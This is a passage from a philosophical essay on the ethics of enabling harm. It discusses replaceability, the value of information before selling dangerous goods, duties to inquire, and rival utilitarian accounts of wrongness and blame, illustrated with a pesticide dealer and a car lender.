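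Norcross has replied that his critics do not undermine his calculation, and that even quite different figures would support the same conduct. In the militia case, if spare stock cut the expected harm of a sale to a tenth of the average, the harm would still be 200 units, far more than a gun seller gains from selling one rifle.

### How people judge a replaceable contributor

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested whether people assign less responsibility to someone who could easily have been replaced. Participants imagined a village that builds ships, each of which needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. If the carpenter who helped had been unavailable, the village would have asked its other carpenters one by one. The researchers calculated each helper's replaceability with the same formula used for the dealer's *r*, and predicted that participants would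 rate more replaceable helpers as less responsible.

In the first experiment, 100 people saw scenes in which each helper had between zero and three possible replacements. They rated from 0 to 100 how responsible each helper was for the ship. Half rated gears in a machine instead of people. Ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, with the biggest drop between none and one. The formula predicted the average ratings very closely, but for 18 of the 50 people who rated craftspeople, a simpler rule fitted better, on which everyone who contributes equally is equally responsible.

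The second experiment, with another 100 people, also varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four replacements who were all likely to be free got an average rating of 63, compared with 70 for one whose four replacements were all busy. So people considered the replacements' availability as well as their number. In the third experiment, 100 Stanford undergraduates also learned how busy the actual helpers had been. Replaceability lowered the ratings again. Ratings were higher for more reliable gears, but how busy the helpers had been made no clear difference.

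These experiments concern credit for building ships, and nobody in them did anything wrong. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for bad outcomes. They cite an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people were willing to let a mouse die for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. This is good evidence that the excuse tempts people, but it doesn't show that they would accept it from somebody else.

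In the model that Wu and Gerstenberg fitted to the first experiment, a craftsperson whom nobody could have replaced gets a responsibility rating of about 88, and one whom somebody would certainly have replaced still gets about 60. If people judge dealers in the same way, they would hold a dealer whose customers would certainly have bought elsewhere about two-thirds as responsible as one whom nobody could have replaced, although an act utilitarian would say that the first dealer's sales changed nothing.

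## The duty to find out before acting

The prospective view seems to let dealers avoid doing wrong simply by not asking about their customers, because a dealer with no evidence against a customer may sell. On this view, the dealer who left the warning about the farmer unopened did no wrong by selling him the tin, but a dealer who read and believed it would have.

The loophole disappears once we count finding out as an act. When the farmer is at the counter, the dealer can sell, refuse, or investigate before deciding. The verdict that the dealer with the unopened letter acted rightly came from comparing selling only with refusing. If opening the letter first had a higher expected value than either, then selling straight away was wrong on the prospective view itself.

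Opening the post probably did have a higher expected value than leaving it unopened. Suppose one unopened letter in 10,000 contains a warning that would prevent a poisoning. If preventing a poisoning is worth 2,000 units, opening a letter is worth 0.2 units on average. That is a fiftieth of what an honest farmer gains from a tin, but the inconvenience of opening an envelope is surely smaller still.

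If, however, the dealer could have made inquiries yesterday but cannot now, the only options at the counter are to sell or refuse. Selling may then be right, even though it was wrong not to inquire yesterday.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the dealer can run a check that identifies every poisoner and never accuses an honest buyer. It costs *c* units per customer, including the dealer's time and the customer's annoyance. The dealer then sells only to honest buyers, who gain 10 units each, so if a share *p* of customers are poisoners, checking has an expected value per customer of

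10(1 − *p*) − *c*.

If one buyer in 1,000 is a poisoner, selling unchecked is worth 7.99 units per customer and checking is worth 9.99 − *c*, where *c* is the burden of the check. Selling unchecked is much better than refusing to sell, but it is wrong whenever *c* is less than 2 units. A dealer may therefore do far more good than harm and still act wrongly.

If one buyer in 100 is a poisoner, selling without checking does more harm than good, so the choice is between refusing, which is worth 0, and checking, which is worth 9.9 − *c*. Checking lets the 99 honest farmers in every 100 customers get their pesticide, but it saves no more lives than refusing would.

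The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. In these two cases it is 2 units and 9.9 units. It peaks at 9.95 units at the break-even share of one poisoner in 201 buyers and falls towards zero as poisoners become rarer. With one poisoner in 10,000 customers, the check is worth only 0.2 units, and a dealer who kept every customer waiting for an hour would probably do more harm than good.

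Real checks miss some poisoners. This table compares the perfect check with one that catches only half the poisoners, before subtracting the cost of the check. It covers the case where the dealer sells to everyone who passes.

| Share of poisoners | Selling unchecked | Perfect check | Check that catches half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.99 | 9.99 | 8.99 |
| 1 in 150 | −3.40 | 9.93 | 3.27 |
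| 1 in 100 | −10.10 | 9.90 | −0.10 |

In the first row, the weaker check is worth 1 unit, half as much as the perfect one. In the second, it turns a trade the dealer ought to give up into one worth continuing. In the last row, it is worth nothing, because one in 199 of the customers who pass is still a poisoner. That is just above the break-even share, so the dealer ought to refuse everybody whatever the check finds.

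Two such checks can be worth running together even when a dealer who considered each one alone would reject both. If the second independently catches half of the poisoners that the first missed, the two together are worth 4.9 units in the last row, minus their cost.

Checks also flag honest people. Suppose one buyer in 1,000 is a poisoner, and the weaker check also flags 5% of honest buyers. Among 10,000 customers it flags five poisoners and about 500 honest people. The dealer should turn away everyone flagged, because one in 101 is a poisoner, which is above the break-even share. The check is then worth only half a unit per customer. If it flagged 20% of honest buyers, only about one flagged customer in 400 would be a poisoner, so the dealer should sell to them anyway and the check would be a waste of time.

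### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

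Good considered someone who can either choose now or first learn, at no cost, which of several possible findings is true. If this person always picks the act with the highest expected value, learning first is at least as good as choosing now. It is better if there is some chance of a finding that would make them regret the act they would have picked. Writing *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on for the available acts, *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on for the possible findings, *P*(*Eₖ*) for the probability of a finding, and *V*(*Aⱼ* | *Eₖ*) for the expected value of an act given that finding, the theorem is

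Σₖ *P*(*Eₖ*) maxⱼ *V*(*Aⱼ* | *Eₖ*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *P*(*Eₖ*) *V*(*Aⱼ* | *Eₖ*).

The left side is the expected value of learning and then choosing the best act given what is learned. The right side is the expected value of choosing one act now. The proof takes three steps.

1. Let *A*\* be the best act on present evidence. Exactly one finding is true, so the value of choosing *A*\* now is the average of its values given each finding, weighted by their probabilities. This is the right side.
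2. Whatever the finding, *A*\* is still available afterwards. The best act given that finding is therefore at least as good as *A*\* given that finding.
3. Multiply both sides of each of these comparisons by the probability of the finding and add them up. The result is the inequality.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare finding out before acting to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximise total income will do at least as well by choosing the best tax scheme for each state as by imposing a single scheme on the whole country.

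With one poisoner in 1,000 buyers, the dealer's best act without a check is to sell. If the customer is honest, the check gains nothing, because the dealer would have sold anyway. If the customer is a poisoner, the check lets the dealer refuse, which is better by 2,000 units. The value of the information is therefore 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 units, as before.

The theorem is about expected value, so true information can still lead to a worse result. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) imagines someone who thinks sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected value of 7, so they plan to stay in. They then learn, correctly, that it is not raining, which raises the expected value of going out to 10. They go out, but it is windy, so they get 6 instead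 of the 8 they would have got by staying in.

A dealer could be unlucky in the same way. The dealer might hear a true report that a customer has quarrelled bitterly with a neighbour and refuse the sale, when the customer only wanted to save a crop. The refusal could still be right on the prospective view.

### When it is better not to look

Few inquiries are free. Ahmed and Salow point out that a "free" inquiry must take no time and mean no lost opportunities, as well as cost no money, so the theorem doesn't advise anyone to have every accountant in town check their tax return. Pettigrew subtracts the cost from the value of the information, as we did with *c*. Sometimes the drawback is the knowledge itself. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, mention a friend who offers to tell you how the novel you are reading ends. For a dealer, the equivalent might be learning about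 a customer's illness or divorce, which the customer would rather keep private.

Another problem is that people may take evidence at face value without asking why they received it. In Pettigrew's example, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, its owner will truthfully tell you that it is rose or teal. If it is ochre, the owner will truthfully tell you that it is teal or ochre. You can take a bet that wins 3 units if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't.

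Before asking, you should refuse the bet because its expected value is −1/3. After either answer, you think the chance of teal is one half, so the bet looks worth 0.5 and you take it. You know in advance that you would take it whatever the answer, so you are better off not asking. Your mistake is forgetting how the owner chooses the answers. The answer "teal or ochre" really means ochre. A dealer who is reassured by references the customer picked makes a similar mistake, because even a poisoner can usually find two people to vouch for them.

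### Doubting one's own reactions

Good's proof also assumes that people are certain they will respond rationally to what they learn. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this. He imagines Ann, who must bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased either way. She can decline to bet, take a bet that wins or loses $1, or take one that wins $2 or loses $10. Before any tosses, her best options have an expected value of zero.

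If Ann sees the first toss land heads, she should put the chance of a second head at 2/3. The $1 bet on heads is then worth a third of a dollar. But she fears that she may overreact, become 90% confident of heads, and take the very risky bet, which would really have an expected value of −$2. If she gives probability *e* to overreacting, watching the first toss is worth

(1 − *e*)/3 − 2*e*,

which is negative when *e* is more than 1/7. Tails would have the same effect, so with that much self-doubt she should look away.

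Neth thinks this explains some familiar practices. Teachers often mark essays without seeing the names because they don't trust themselves to give the right weight to a student's earlier grades. A dealer with a prejudice against some group of customers might likewise be wise not to learn where a buyer was born. The tendency to overrate such details is a good reason to avoid them, but it doesn't give a dealer a good reason to avoid evidence of murder. A dealer who worries about overreacting to rumours can decide beforehand which reports would justify a refusal, or ask a calmer colleague to read them.

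### Vague probabilities

Bradley and Steele raise a different difficulty. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a coin to pick an urn and then draws a marble from it. You can bet that the marble is black, winning 3 units if it is and losing 1 if it is white. The probability of black is one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1 unit.

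Now suppose you can learn which urn the coin picked. That urn might hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the bet is now worth anything from −1 to 3. If you always choose the option with the best worst case, you will turn the bet down and get nothing. If you foresee this, you would pay up to 1 unit not to be told.

A dealer who follows the same rule might sell to customers in general but refuse anyone who mentions coming from a village the dealer knows nothing about. Bradley and Steele find it hard to see why anyone should pay to avoid free evidence, since a sensible person would just ignore evidence that didn't help. They defend a more permissive rule, which sometimes allows people to pay to avoid evidence but never requires it. I think the example is a stronger objection to worst-case reasoning than to asking customers questions.

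### When other people react

The theorem also assumes that looking doesn't change the situation. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence, and has put $1 in it. If you choose without evidence, you get the dollar. If you first read a note that is 90% reliable about where the money is, you will follow the note and get 90 cents on average.

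Dealers are more likely to face people who want the information they collect. Suppose a dealer asks every customer how much pesticide they keep and where they keep it. The answers may expose a few poisoners, but a burglar who got hold of them would know which barns to break into. The expected harm from keeping this list counts against the check, though the dealer might reduce it by burning the answers every evening. Poisoners may also adapt. Once word gets round that the dealer refuses anyone who cannot name a crop, they will learn to name one, and a check that caught half of them may soon catch hardly any.

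Neth notes that Good's argument doesn't apply to decisions about whether someone else should learn something. A dealer may be right to read a report about a customer and also right to keep it from an assistant who would react by refusing to serve the customer's whole family.

### Why a dealer may prefer not to know

None of these exceptions applies to the ordinary dealer who would rather not ask. Such a dealer usually prefers not to ask because the dealer's interests differ from the victims'.

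Suppose the dealer considers only their own interests and gains 1 unit from each sale. One buyer in 100 is a poisoner, and a perfect check is free. Knowingly selling to a poisoner would expose the dealer to guilt and perhaps prison, a combined loss of 50 units. A dealer who never checks earns 1 unit per customer, while one who checks refuses the poisoners and earns an average of 0.99. So the dealer is slightly better off not knowing, and would pay a little to avoid finding out.

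This is consistent with Good's theorem because the information is not free to the dealer. Selling to a poisoner gains the dealer 1 unit without the information and loses the dealer 49 with it. But if we count everyone's well-being, the check prevents an expected 20 units of harm per customer and reduces profit by 0.01 units. The dealer can truthfully say "I would never sell to anyone I knew to be a poisoner," and that is why the dealer doesn't want to know. This doesn't settle how much blame the dealer deserves for it.

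Attitudes to risk can also make people avoid information. Kinney and Bright, in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, discuss the claim that many white men don't know how socially dominant they are, even where they could easily find out. They explain this ignorance with a theory of choice that lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. On such theories, it can be rational to turn down free information. Risk aversion is no excuse for doing so on the prospective view, which weights each outcome only by its probability.

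### Duties that depend on beliefs

Some non-utilitarians also think that people ought to find things out. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of a driver who should check that nobody is behind the car before reversing. She derives such obligations from others we already have, such as the obligation not to harm people.

Holly Smith's *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* (2014) argues that some rivals of utilitarianism have a "fatal flaw" because they cannot properly require people to gather information. These rivals are *deontological* theories, which hold that people have duties, such as keeping promises, that do not depend only on producing the best results. The versions Smith criticizes make these duties depend on the agent's beliefs. They say that people ought to do what they *believe* will keep their promises,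 which is easier to follow than a duty to keep them in fact.

One solution would be a separate duty to inform oneself, but it is hard to say what it would require. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) says that a duty to question all our beliefs seems poor advice, while a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree is too vague to help. The alternative is to derive the duty from other duties, as Pongiglione does. Smith argues against this using the case of Claire, a manager who has to dismiss either Max or Mina. Justice requires her to dismiss whichever she believes is less productive or, if she has no belief about that, the more recent recruit, who is Max. She could easily find out who is less productive.

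Suppose that dismissing the less productive person after an investigation fulfils a duty worth 2 points, while dismissing Max in ignorance fulfils one worth only 1. On a theory that makes duties depend on beliefs, Claire creates the weightier duty by investigating. The difference in weight therefore doesn't show that she should investigate, if Smith is right that people have no general reason to create weighty duties.

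Smith compares Claire to Devon, who can promise to look after one friend's cat or another's goldfish, when either friend could easily find somebody else. The promise about the cat would be weightier, but Devon has no reason to prefer making it. She concludes that breaking a duty we have created counts against us, but fulfilling it doesn't count in our favor. Claire will do her duty whether she investigates or not, so neither choice counts for or against her, and she has no reason to investigate.

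This brings back the dealer's loophole. If dealers' only duty is not to sell to people they believe are poisoners, a dealer who asks no questions, and so has no such beliefs, can sell to everyone without breaking it.

Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, replies that Claire and Devon are in different positions. If Claire dismisses Max in ignorance, something about it is regrettable, as when an employer who cannot afford a living wage pays as close to one as possible. Claire and the employer both act permissibly but fall short of an ideal. Devon's choice of the goldfish is not regrettable, because the ideal for promises is only to keep the ones we make. Swenson therefore gives more weight to acts that come closer to the relevant ideal, and concludes that Claire ought to investigate.

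Ideals can also conflict. Swenson describes Daisy, whose daughter is seriously ill. If Daisy researches clinics, she will find that the best one is far away, and taking her daughter there will mean breaking a promise to give a lecture. If she doesn't, she can use the local clinic and keep the promise. Swenson says Daisy should do the research because getting the best care for her child is the more important ideal.

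These verdicts are plausible, but Swenson reaches them partly by working backwards. When it seems clear that someone ought to gather information, he takes this as evidence that failing to do so would be regrettable, and assigns the weights to match. This may show that a belief-based theory is consistent with a duty to inquire, but it does little to help a dealer decide how many questions to ask.

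Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, similarly objects that Swenson's account doesn't cover investigations that are only 99% reliable. He also argues that getting closer to an ideal is not always an improvement. For example, Claire might learn who is less productive by reading Max's and Mina's private messages, but it is doubtful that this would make the dismissal more just.

Lee-Stronach's own solution replaces Claire's beliefs with degrees of confidence. Suppose dismissing the right person scores 0 and dismissing the wrong one scores about −1. Claire thinks Max and Mina are about equally likely to be the less productive, so if she acts now, her expected score is about −0.5. If she first carries out an investigation that is 99% accurate, it is about −0.01. She therefore ought to investigate, even though fulfilling a duty never scores above zero. The argument applies Good's theorem to duties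 instead of well-being.

Smith could object to the −1. On the theory she is criticising, Claire does her duty if she dismisses Max in ignorance, so the score should be 0 even if Mina was less productive. On Lee-Stronach's version, dismissing the wrong person is bad whether or not Claire has any belief about who that is, and her confidence affects only how much she should worry about it. This seems a better theory, but it is not quite the one Smith attacked. It would also count selling to a poisoner as bad when the dealer suspects nothing, which closes the loophole.

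A deontologist who takes this route still has to decide how much trouble and intrusion to accept for a small reduction in the risk of doing something wrong. If one buyer in 1,000 is a poisoner, a utilitarian can calculate that a perfect check is worth up to 2 units per customer. If the deontologist also thinks that honest customers have a right not to answer personal questions, they have to say whether the risk of a poisoning can outweigh that right. *Duty and Doubt* acknowledges that deontologists have offered no systematic account of decisions under doubt, and sets out to develop one.

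## Acting wrongly and deserving blame

A dealer who skips an easy and useful check acts wrongly on the prospective view. Utilitarians have usually treated whether the dealer also deserves blame as a separate question, because an act and other people's reaction to it have different effects. In Race, the loan led to a pedestrian's injuries, while shouting at the lender afterwards might lead to a quarrel, an apology or more careful lending.

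It follows that someone can act wrongly without deserving blame, like the lender whose borrower lied about visiting her mother in hospital. Someone can also deserve blame for acting rightly. J. J. C. Smart discusses an example in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). The British government in wartime asks households to keep their rooms no warmer than 50°F. A utilitarian Frenchman living in England works out that nearly everyone will comply, so heating his home to 70°F will do no harm and make him much more comfortable. Smart accepts that the Frenchman ought to do this if he can keep it secret, but adds that other people should condemn and punish him if they find out.

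### Mill on wrongness and punishment

John Stuart Mill tied wrongness and blame much more closely together. In chapter V of his *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person ought to be punished for it, whether by law, by public opinion or by "the reproaches of his own conscience." He compared a duty to a debt, which others may exact. He did not count something as a duty if we would like people to do it, and may even despise them for not doing it, but do not think they should be punished.

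Mill's account lets a utilitarian say that an act can fall short of the best without being wrong. Suppose the lender in Race refuses to hand over the keys and goes back to bed, when an hour's conversation might have persuaded the woman not to race at all. The lender could have done better, but few people would think the refusal calls for punishment or even a bad conscience, so on Mill's account it is not wrong. Lending her the car while knowing her plans calls for at least a bad conscience, so it is wrong. A lender who believed the story about the hospital has no reason for self-reproach, so that loan was not wrong, however badly it ended. On Mill's account, therefore, a lender who acts wrongly always deserves some blame.

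It is unclear what "ought to be punished" means here. Mason (2025), in *Degrees and Demands*, reports that Norcross considered two readings and rejected both. On the first, somebody has a duty to punish the wrongdoer. But this explains one duty by another, and the duty to punish would need the same explanation. On the second, punishing the person would have the best results. This makes wrongness depend on facts that have nothing to do with the act. Suppose two lenders in different towns make identical loans with identical results, and a newspaper later happens to report only one of the cases, so that punishing that lender would deter others. It would be absurd to conclude that only that lender had acted wrongly.

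Mason prefers a third reading, on which an act is wrong if punishment would be *fitting*, whether or not it would do any good. This suits Mill's comparison of duty with debt. Mill allowed that prudence, or other people's interests, might be a reason not to enforce a duty, although the person who owed it could not complain if somebody did. Similarly, a debtor still owes the money even if the creditor decides not to collect it. Mason's reading is probably the best of the three, but a utilitarian who accepts it has to explain what makes punishment fitting, if not its usefulness.

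### Sidgwick and Smart on the usefulness of blame

In Sidgwick's view, a utilitarian must hold that it is always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what one believes will most promote general happiness. But he did not think people should blame each other every time they fall short of this standard. Remorse and disapproval are painful, so he advised against using them where any improvement in behaviour would be slight or doubtful. He thought it natural and useful to compare people with an average standard and praise those who rise above it, because people need encouragement as well as criticism. He also thought one could consistently admire a motive worth encouraging while disapproving of the act it led to.

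Suppose, for illustration, that the race in Race gives the borrower 5 units of pleasure and exposes people on the road to 40 units of expected harm, a net loss of 35. Suppose also that a friend's reproach would hurt the lender by 3 units and lower the chance of another such loan from 50% to 30%. The reproach would then prevent an expected loss of 0.2 × 35 = 7 units, which is more than the 3 units of hurt, so the friend should reproach the lender. If the lender acted out of loyalty, the friend can praise the loyalty and still condemn the loan.

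Blaming the lender has different results if the borrower lied. A reproach would not help the lender see through the next convincing lie, and it might make the lender turn away people who really need to get to a hospital. So on Sidgwick's approach, nobody should blame that lender.

Smart developed this approach and set out terms for it. He called an act "right" if it actually has the best results, and "rational" if it is likely to have them on the evidence the agent has. He used "good" and "bad" for agents and motives. Suppose a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 jumps into a river and saves a drowning man, who turns out to be Hitler. Smart says that the rescuer did the wrong thing from a good motive, and that we should perhaps give him a medal, because people with this motive usually do good.

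The philosopher A. N. Prior objected to utilitarianism with the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. It seemed absurd to him to hold the blacksmith responsible for the loss of a kingdom, and the missing nail mattered only because someone else's negligence had left the army one cannon short. Smart replied that the blacksmith's carelessness was very wrong but hardly blameworthy, because blaming him severely might make him so anxious that he shod horses even worse. Smart called the notion of responsibility "a piece of metaphysical nonsense" and proposed asking whom it would be useful to blame. After such a close battle, that would mean blaming quite a lot of people a little, though if the army had lost because its general was drunk, it would be useful to blame him a great deal.

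On Smart's view, the lender who knew about the race acted wrongly and irrationally, and blaming him would be useful. The lender who believed the hospital story acted just as wrongly, since the pedestrian's injuries were the same, but he acted rationally, and blaming him would be useless. Luck affects only whether the lending was wrong. If the woman had raced without hitting anybody, lending her the car might have been right, but the lender who knew about the race would have been just as blameworthy. Smart says the same about the blacksmith, who would have deserved as much blame if the extra cannon had arrived.

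Smart admitted that most people mean something else by blame. He thought that when they call a man wicked, they half believe his soul has something like a yellow stain on it. Smart didn't believe in such stains, but he thought a utilitarian might still find it useful to call people wicked, just as a man about to be boiled by cannibals might find it useful to tell them that an eclipse shows the gods' displeasure. So a utilitarian who calls the lender wicked may be relying on other people's superstition, which is awkward for a theory of blame.

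### Whether usefulness can make someone deserve blame

Suppose the lender who knew about the race is now dying, and nobody else will ever hear of the loan. A reproach would prevent nothing and would spoil the lender's last week, so it is probably kinder and better to say nothing. But the lender still seems to deserve blame. Now suppose the whole town wrongly believes that a neighbour lent the car. Blaming the neighbour would frighten every car owner into being more careful, but the neighbour would not deserve it.

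In her earlier paper on moral responsibility, Mason offers an explanation of what has gone wrong. She grants that Smart may be right about praising and blaming as actions. But in what seems the more important sense, blame is an attitude, which she compares to belief. People should believe there is a tree outside the window if the evidence suggests there is one, whether or not the belief would do them any good. Likewise, the benefits of holding someone responsible have no bearing on whether that person *is* responsible. Mason allows that people may in some sense construct the facts about responsibility, but she still thinks it a fundamental mistake to give benefits as reasons for taking someone to be responsible.

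Tannenbaum (2018), in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, makes a similar point about emotions. She argues that an emotion is justified only if it is reasonable to hold the belief that goes with it. Fury at a customer service manager may be useful without being justified. Resentment goes with the belief that somebody has done wrong. The pedestrian's resentment of a deceived lender may help her get more compensation, but it is unjustified once she learns about the lie.

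Utilitarians can accept part of this objection. Telling the lender off is an act, so they can still judge it by its results, as Sidgwick and Smart did. They can then say that the dying lender deserves blame even though nobody should express it. But they then need an account of what it is to deserve blame, and they cannot base it on the usefulness of a particular reproach.

### Justifying the practice

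One reply is to judge the whole practice of holding people responsible by its consequences. Mason describes Manuel Vargas's *Building Better Beings* (2013) as a defence of this more moderate view. Vargas argues that broadly consequentialist considerations justify the practice, but he does not use consequences to settle whether a person is responsible for a particular act.

A football referee awards a penalty because a defender committed a foul, and it would be corrupt to award one because the match had become boring. But the people who write the rules can reasonably ask which rules make for a good game. Similarly, if the best practice is to blame people who knowingly endanger others, the dying lender deserves blame and the innocent neighbour does not, whatever the effects of blaming either of them.

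This deals well with the examples, but a critic can raise the objection again about the practice as a whole. Suppose a society would have fewer reckless drivers if everyone also blamed the drivers' parents. That would not make the parents deserve blame. Vargas could reply that such a practice would do great damage to families, which is very likely true and explains why the practice would be bad. But the critic thinks the parents would be innocent even if the practice were good.

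### Blame for lack of concern

The other reply bases blameworthiness on facts about the agent. In *Degrees and Demands*, Mason argues that blame is fitting because of the quality of the agent's will, as shown in their intentions. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, reports Richard Arneson's suggestion that people are to blame when they fail to give others due impartial consideration. Utilitarians can easily adopt this, since their theory is built on impartial concern for everyone's well-being.

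In Race, the loan gives the borrower 5 units of pleasure but imposes 40 units of expected harm on strangers. A lender who knows this and makes the loan for the borrower's pleasure treats a stranger's well-being as worth at most an eighth as much as the borrower's. That shows a serious lack of concern, whether or not anybody is hurt. The lender who believed the hospital story showed no lack of concern for anyone. A lender who honestly misjudged the danger may have acted wrongly but deserves much less blame than one who saw it and did not care.

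If the standard were applied strictly, nearly everybody would be blameworthy, because nearly everybody cares more about their friends than about strangers. A utilitarian could borrow Sidgwick's average standard and count people as blameworthy only if they show less concern for strangers than most people do. This is more workable, but someone could become blameworthy just because everyone else had improved.

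Some people also seem to deserve blame without any lack of concern. Tannenbaum describes a nurse who wants to do the best for his patients but is too confident in his memory. He doesn't write down the doctor's instructions and gives a patient the wrong dose, which causes a seizure. Tannenbaum holds that the nurse is to blame although his will is good. She does not discuss enabling, but a kindly shopkeeper who is sure that he can recognise a poisoner by sight would be in much the same position. Some nurses who fail to write down a dose may not care enough, but that is hard to believe of one who is devoted to his patients and simply vain about his memory.

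Norcross combines the two replies. He distrusts gut feelings about when blame is fitting, because religions, rulers and corporations have influenced them so much. He therefore starts from consequentialism and asks which traits conflict with it most, such as a desire to make others suffer or a callous indifference to their suffering. In his view, these traits deserve blame, and by extension so do the acts that typically come from them. He would defend the practice of calling such acts "wrong" by comparing its results with those of other practices.

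People without a bad trait can still act in ways typical of those who have it. Someone too shy to refuse a pushy friend may hand over the keys just as a callous person would. On Norcross's proposal, the loan counts as blameworthy because callous people typically make such loans, even though this lender is not callous.

### Acts that are only better or worse

In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Norcross defends scalar consequentialism. On his account, people have stronger or weaker reasons to choose an act, but they are never required to choose it.

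His main argument is that any line between right and wrong would be arbitrary. If the pesticide dealer's only alternative to selling unchecked is refusing, a sale is worth about +0.05 units when one in 202 buyers is a poisoner and about −0.05 when one in 200 is. That difference of a tenth of a unit, a hundredth of what an honest farmer gains from a tin, turns a right act into a wrong one. Calling acts wrong also hides large differences between them. With one poisoner in 1,000 buyers and a perfect check that costs nothing, selling unchecked is 2 units worse than checking, and refusing is almost 10 units worse. A utilitarian who demands the best act must call both equally wrong, while a scalar utilitarian says only how much worse each one is.

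Lawlor (2009) replies that there is nothing wrong with deriving a sharp category from a property that comes in degrees, and that the threshold need not always be arbitrary. Exam boards do something similar when they set a pass mark. He thinks Norcross's argument shows only that consequentialists do not care about permissibility. But he concedes that scalar consequentialism may be the most honest form of the theory.

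If Norcross is right, then at the fundamental level little is left of the claim that enabling is wrong. Once we know that lending the car was 35 units worse than refusing, there is no further fundamental fact about whether it was wrong. Norcross thinks that people can still call acts wrong, but what they mean depends on the conversation. They mean that the act is worse than the option they tacitly treat as the standard. Most people would expect the lender at least to refuse, so they can truly say that the loan was wrong. Campaigners for road safety may expect a call to the police as well, so they can truly say that refusing without calling was wrong too. The two groups need not disagree about any of the effects.

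Norcross treats "harm" in the same way, which matters for enablers who say that they left the victim no worse off. He imagines a person who can press one of a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. A victim will suffer terribly if the person presses 99, less with each lower number, and not at all with 0. If the person presses nothing, the victim will suffer slightly more than with 99. Someone who presses 99 has left the victim better off than doing nothing would have. But pressing 0 was just as easy, so in almost any conversation people would say that this person harmed the victim. Similarly, a dealer might sell a poisoner a slightly weaker pesticide than the shop across the road would have sold. If the dealer could as easily have refused and warned the victim, people who say that the dealer harmed the victim are right.

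Mason objects that a morality without demands has no place for blame. She compares it to a doctor who describes the options and never tells anybody what to do. This is fine when an adult is deciding whether to have an operation, but if a child will die without one and the parents refuse, the doctor must overrule them. In the child's case, the reasons amount to a demand. Mason argues that we can blame people only for ignoring a demand. If somebody eats cornflakes instead of a gourmet meal, there may have been a reason to choose the meal, but we can't blame them. *Right and Wrong*, another criticism of Norcross, likewise argues that obligation and permissibility essentially concern feelings such as blame and guilt.

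Mason thinks that demands come in degrees, and she does not defend a sharp line between right and wrong. For example, a parent's demands "you must do your homework" and "you must not accept friend requests from strangers" differ in strength. On this view, the demand not to lend a car to a street racer is much stronger than the demand to ask a borrower how long she has been driving.

Norcross replies that the reasons for saving the child are far stronger than the reasons for respecting the parents' wishes, and that very strong reasons can feel like commands. He also thinks that societies probably do better if they blame people for ignoring some kinds of reasons and not others, which would explain why nobody is blamed for eating cornflakes. This reply is fairly convincing in the lender's case. Norcross can tell the pedestrian that the loan was far worse than refusing and that the lender was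 callous, and it would be odd for her to complain that neither is a criticism. But he cannot tell her that, at the most basic level, morality forbade the loan.

### Four lenders

The theories differ most clearly when the lender's state of mind varies. In the first case, the lender knows that the woman will race. In the second, the lender has heard her talk about the race all week but does not make the connection. (A lender who deliberately avoided finding out would raise further questions about blame.) In the third, she has told a convincing lie about the hospital. In all three cases, she races and hits the pedestrian. In the fourth, the lender hopes that she will crash, but the race goes off safely, everybody enjoys it, and no other choice would have turned out better.

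The difference between the second lender and the third depends on what it is reasonable to expect of people. Tannenbaum contrasts a student who hits a pedestrian while texting and driving with a homeowner who flips a light switch and, through a bizarre electrical fault, electrocutes her neighbour. The homeowner could have discovered the fault by taking the switch apart, but nobody should have to do that before turning on a light. The student should have known that texting while driving was dangerous.

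The row for Vargas assumes that the best practice of blame would be close to the present one. The row for the prospective view combines that view with blame for lack of concern.

| Theory | Knew | Should have known | Could not have known | Meant harm, caused none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mill | Wrong; deserves reproach | Wrong; deserves some reproach | Not wrong; deserves no reproach | Wrong; deserves reproach |
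| Sidgwick | Knowingly wrong; blame useful | Not knowingly wrong; mild blame useful | Not knowingly wrong; blame useless | Knowingly wrong; blame useful |
| Smart | Wrong; blame useful | Wrong; some blame useful | Wrong; blame useless | Right; blame useful |
| Vargas | No view on wrongness; blameworthy | No view on wrongness; somewhat blameworthy | No view on wrongness; blameless | No view on wrongness; blameworthy |
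| Prospective view | Wrong; blameworthy | Wrong; blameworthy if careless of others | Right; blameless | Wrong; very blameworthy |
| Norcross | Much worse than refusing; blameworthy for callousness | Much worse than refusing; blameworthy if indifferent | Much worse than refusing; blameless | No worse than refusing; blameworthy for malice |

The theories largely agree about blame, though for different reasons, and disagree mostly about wrongness. Smart's verdict on the third lender conflicts with Mason's view that a theory should count an act as wrong only if the agent could reasonably be held responsible for acting wrongly. This requirement may limit utilitarianism in other ways too.

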